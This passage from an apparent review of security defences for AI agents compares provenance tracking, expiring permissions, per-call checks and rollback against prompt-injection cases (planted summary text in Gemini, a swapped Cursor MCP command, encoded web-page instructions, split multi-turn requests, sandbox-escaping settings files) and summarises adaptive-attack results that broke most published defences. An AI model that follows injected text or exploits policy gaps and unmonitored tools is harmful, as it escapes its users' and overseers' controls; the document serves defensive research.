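All the evidence must also belong to the same approval. In one example, a user gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8. The user gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still valid but refers to an old version, while approval 4 refers to the current version but is no longer valid. A system that looks for a valid approval and a current version separately will find both, although nobody currently approves a change to version 8. In symbols, for approvals J and conditions s, the careless system tests

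∀s ∃J: J meets s

when it should test

∃J ∀s: J meets s

The first line says that every condition is met by some approval, and the second says that one approval meets them all.

In tests with coding agents, a service that checked only the files published all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn, while a service with commit-time authorisation published none. After being refused, the agents published to a test site for which they had separate permission in 11 of the 12 cases, so they could still do some useful work. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average. Its guarantee covers only facts listed in the policy and actions that pass through the protected service.

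### Which cases each defence would have stopped

The table applies the four defences to seven cases. The entries are inferences from how each defence works, not test results.

| Case | Provenance tracking | Expiring permissions | Check before each call | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's delayed tool calls | Yes, if outside text never reaches the planning model | Yes, if access ends with the summary | Only if the policy forbids the action | Only for changes such as a false memory |
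| Cursor's swapped MCP command | No | Only after the permission expires | No, because starting a server is not a tool call | Only for changes to files |
| A ticket whose price rises | No | No | Only if the call states the price | Only if the seller allows cancellation |
| Encoded instructions on a web page | Yes | Only for actions outside the permission | Only for forbidden actions | Only for changes to files |
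| A harmful request divided across messages | No | No | No | No |
| An unlisted command that deletes files | Only if outside text controls the command | Yes, if the files are outside the permission | Only if the policy covers what it does | Yes |
| A settings file that runs outside the sandbox | Only if a policy covers the file | Yes, if the contract excludes the file | Only if the policy names the file | Yes, if no program has read it yet |

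The condition on the first entry for Gemini matters in long conversations, where the user sees a summary in one turn and replies in the next. If the harness adds the summary to the planning model's context so that the model can understand the reply, any text planted in the summary reaches that model too.

None of the four defences reliably prevents the overpriced ticket, because the price came from the right source and the agent had permission to buy. Preventing it requires validation before execution or a seller that accepts a maximum price. A check before each call could enforce the limit if the agent bought the ticket through a tool that takes the price as an argument, but clicking a button doesn't pass a price that could be checked. Likewise, binding an approval to a hash addresses Cursor's swapped command more directly than any defence in the table.

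All four defences treat the user's instructions as trusted and control what an agent does with its tools. They don't stop a harmful request divided across turns, because the user is the attacker and the harmful result is text. Only a filter that reads the whole conversation addresses this case.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail once attackers adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attackers who tailored their approach to each defence and had plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

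Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, use the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's task. The standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95%. In a contest with over 500 participants, people found another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

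Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how much effort each defence took to break, and their rates can't be compared across defences because the tests differed. An ordinary criminal may not have the time or computing power they assumed. But a static test doesn't show how quickly a defence will fail, and an attacker who finds a working method can share it. SafeBreach's bypass of Gemini's new consent check is an example from a real product.

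The defences that Nasr and colleagues discuss in most detail rely on prompts or training to make the model itself resist attacks. CaMeL, PORTICO and the Open Agent Passport enforce their rules in ordinary software, so more persuasive text does not weaken them. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a mistake in the policy, a tool the monitor does not cover, or a harmful combination of permitted actions.

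The published tests hardly explore those possibilities. The rerun of CaMeL had no attackers. Santos-Grueiro wrote the late requests that PORTICO refused. Contestants in the bank contest could adapt and had a reason to, since the prize for the hardest level was $5,000, but that level permitted no payments at all. The later replay used more realistic policies, but the messages had already been written, so nobody could change tactics after a refusal.

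Policy mistakes may be the easiest of these weaknesses to find. Rashidi observes that every enforcement mechanism in his review depends on a correct policy, and none measures how often policies are correct. Chen and Lin studied denylists written by real developers and found that most had gaps, which gives reason to doubt that policies are usually correct. Rashidi suggests testing access-control systems with the commands that got past those lists, which none of the papers he reviewed had done.
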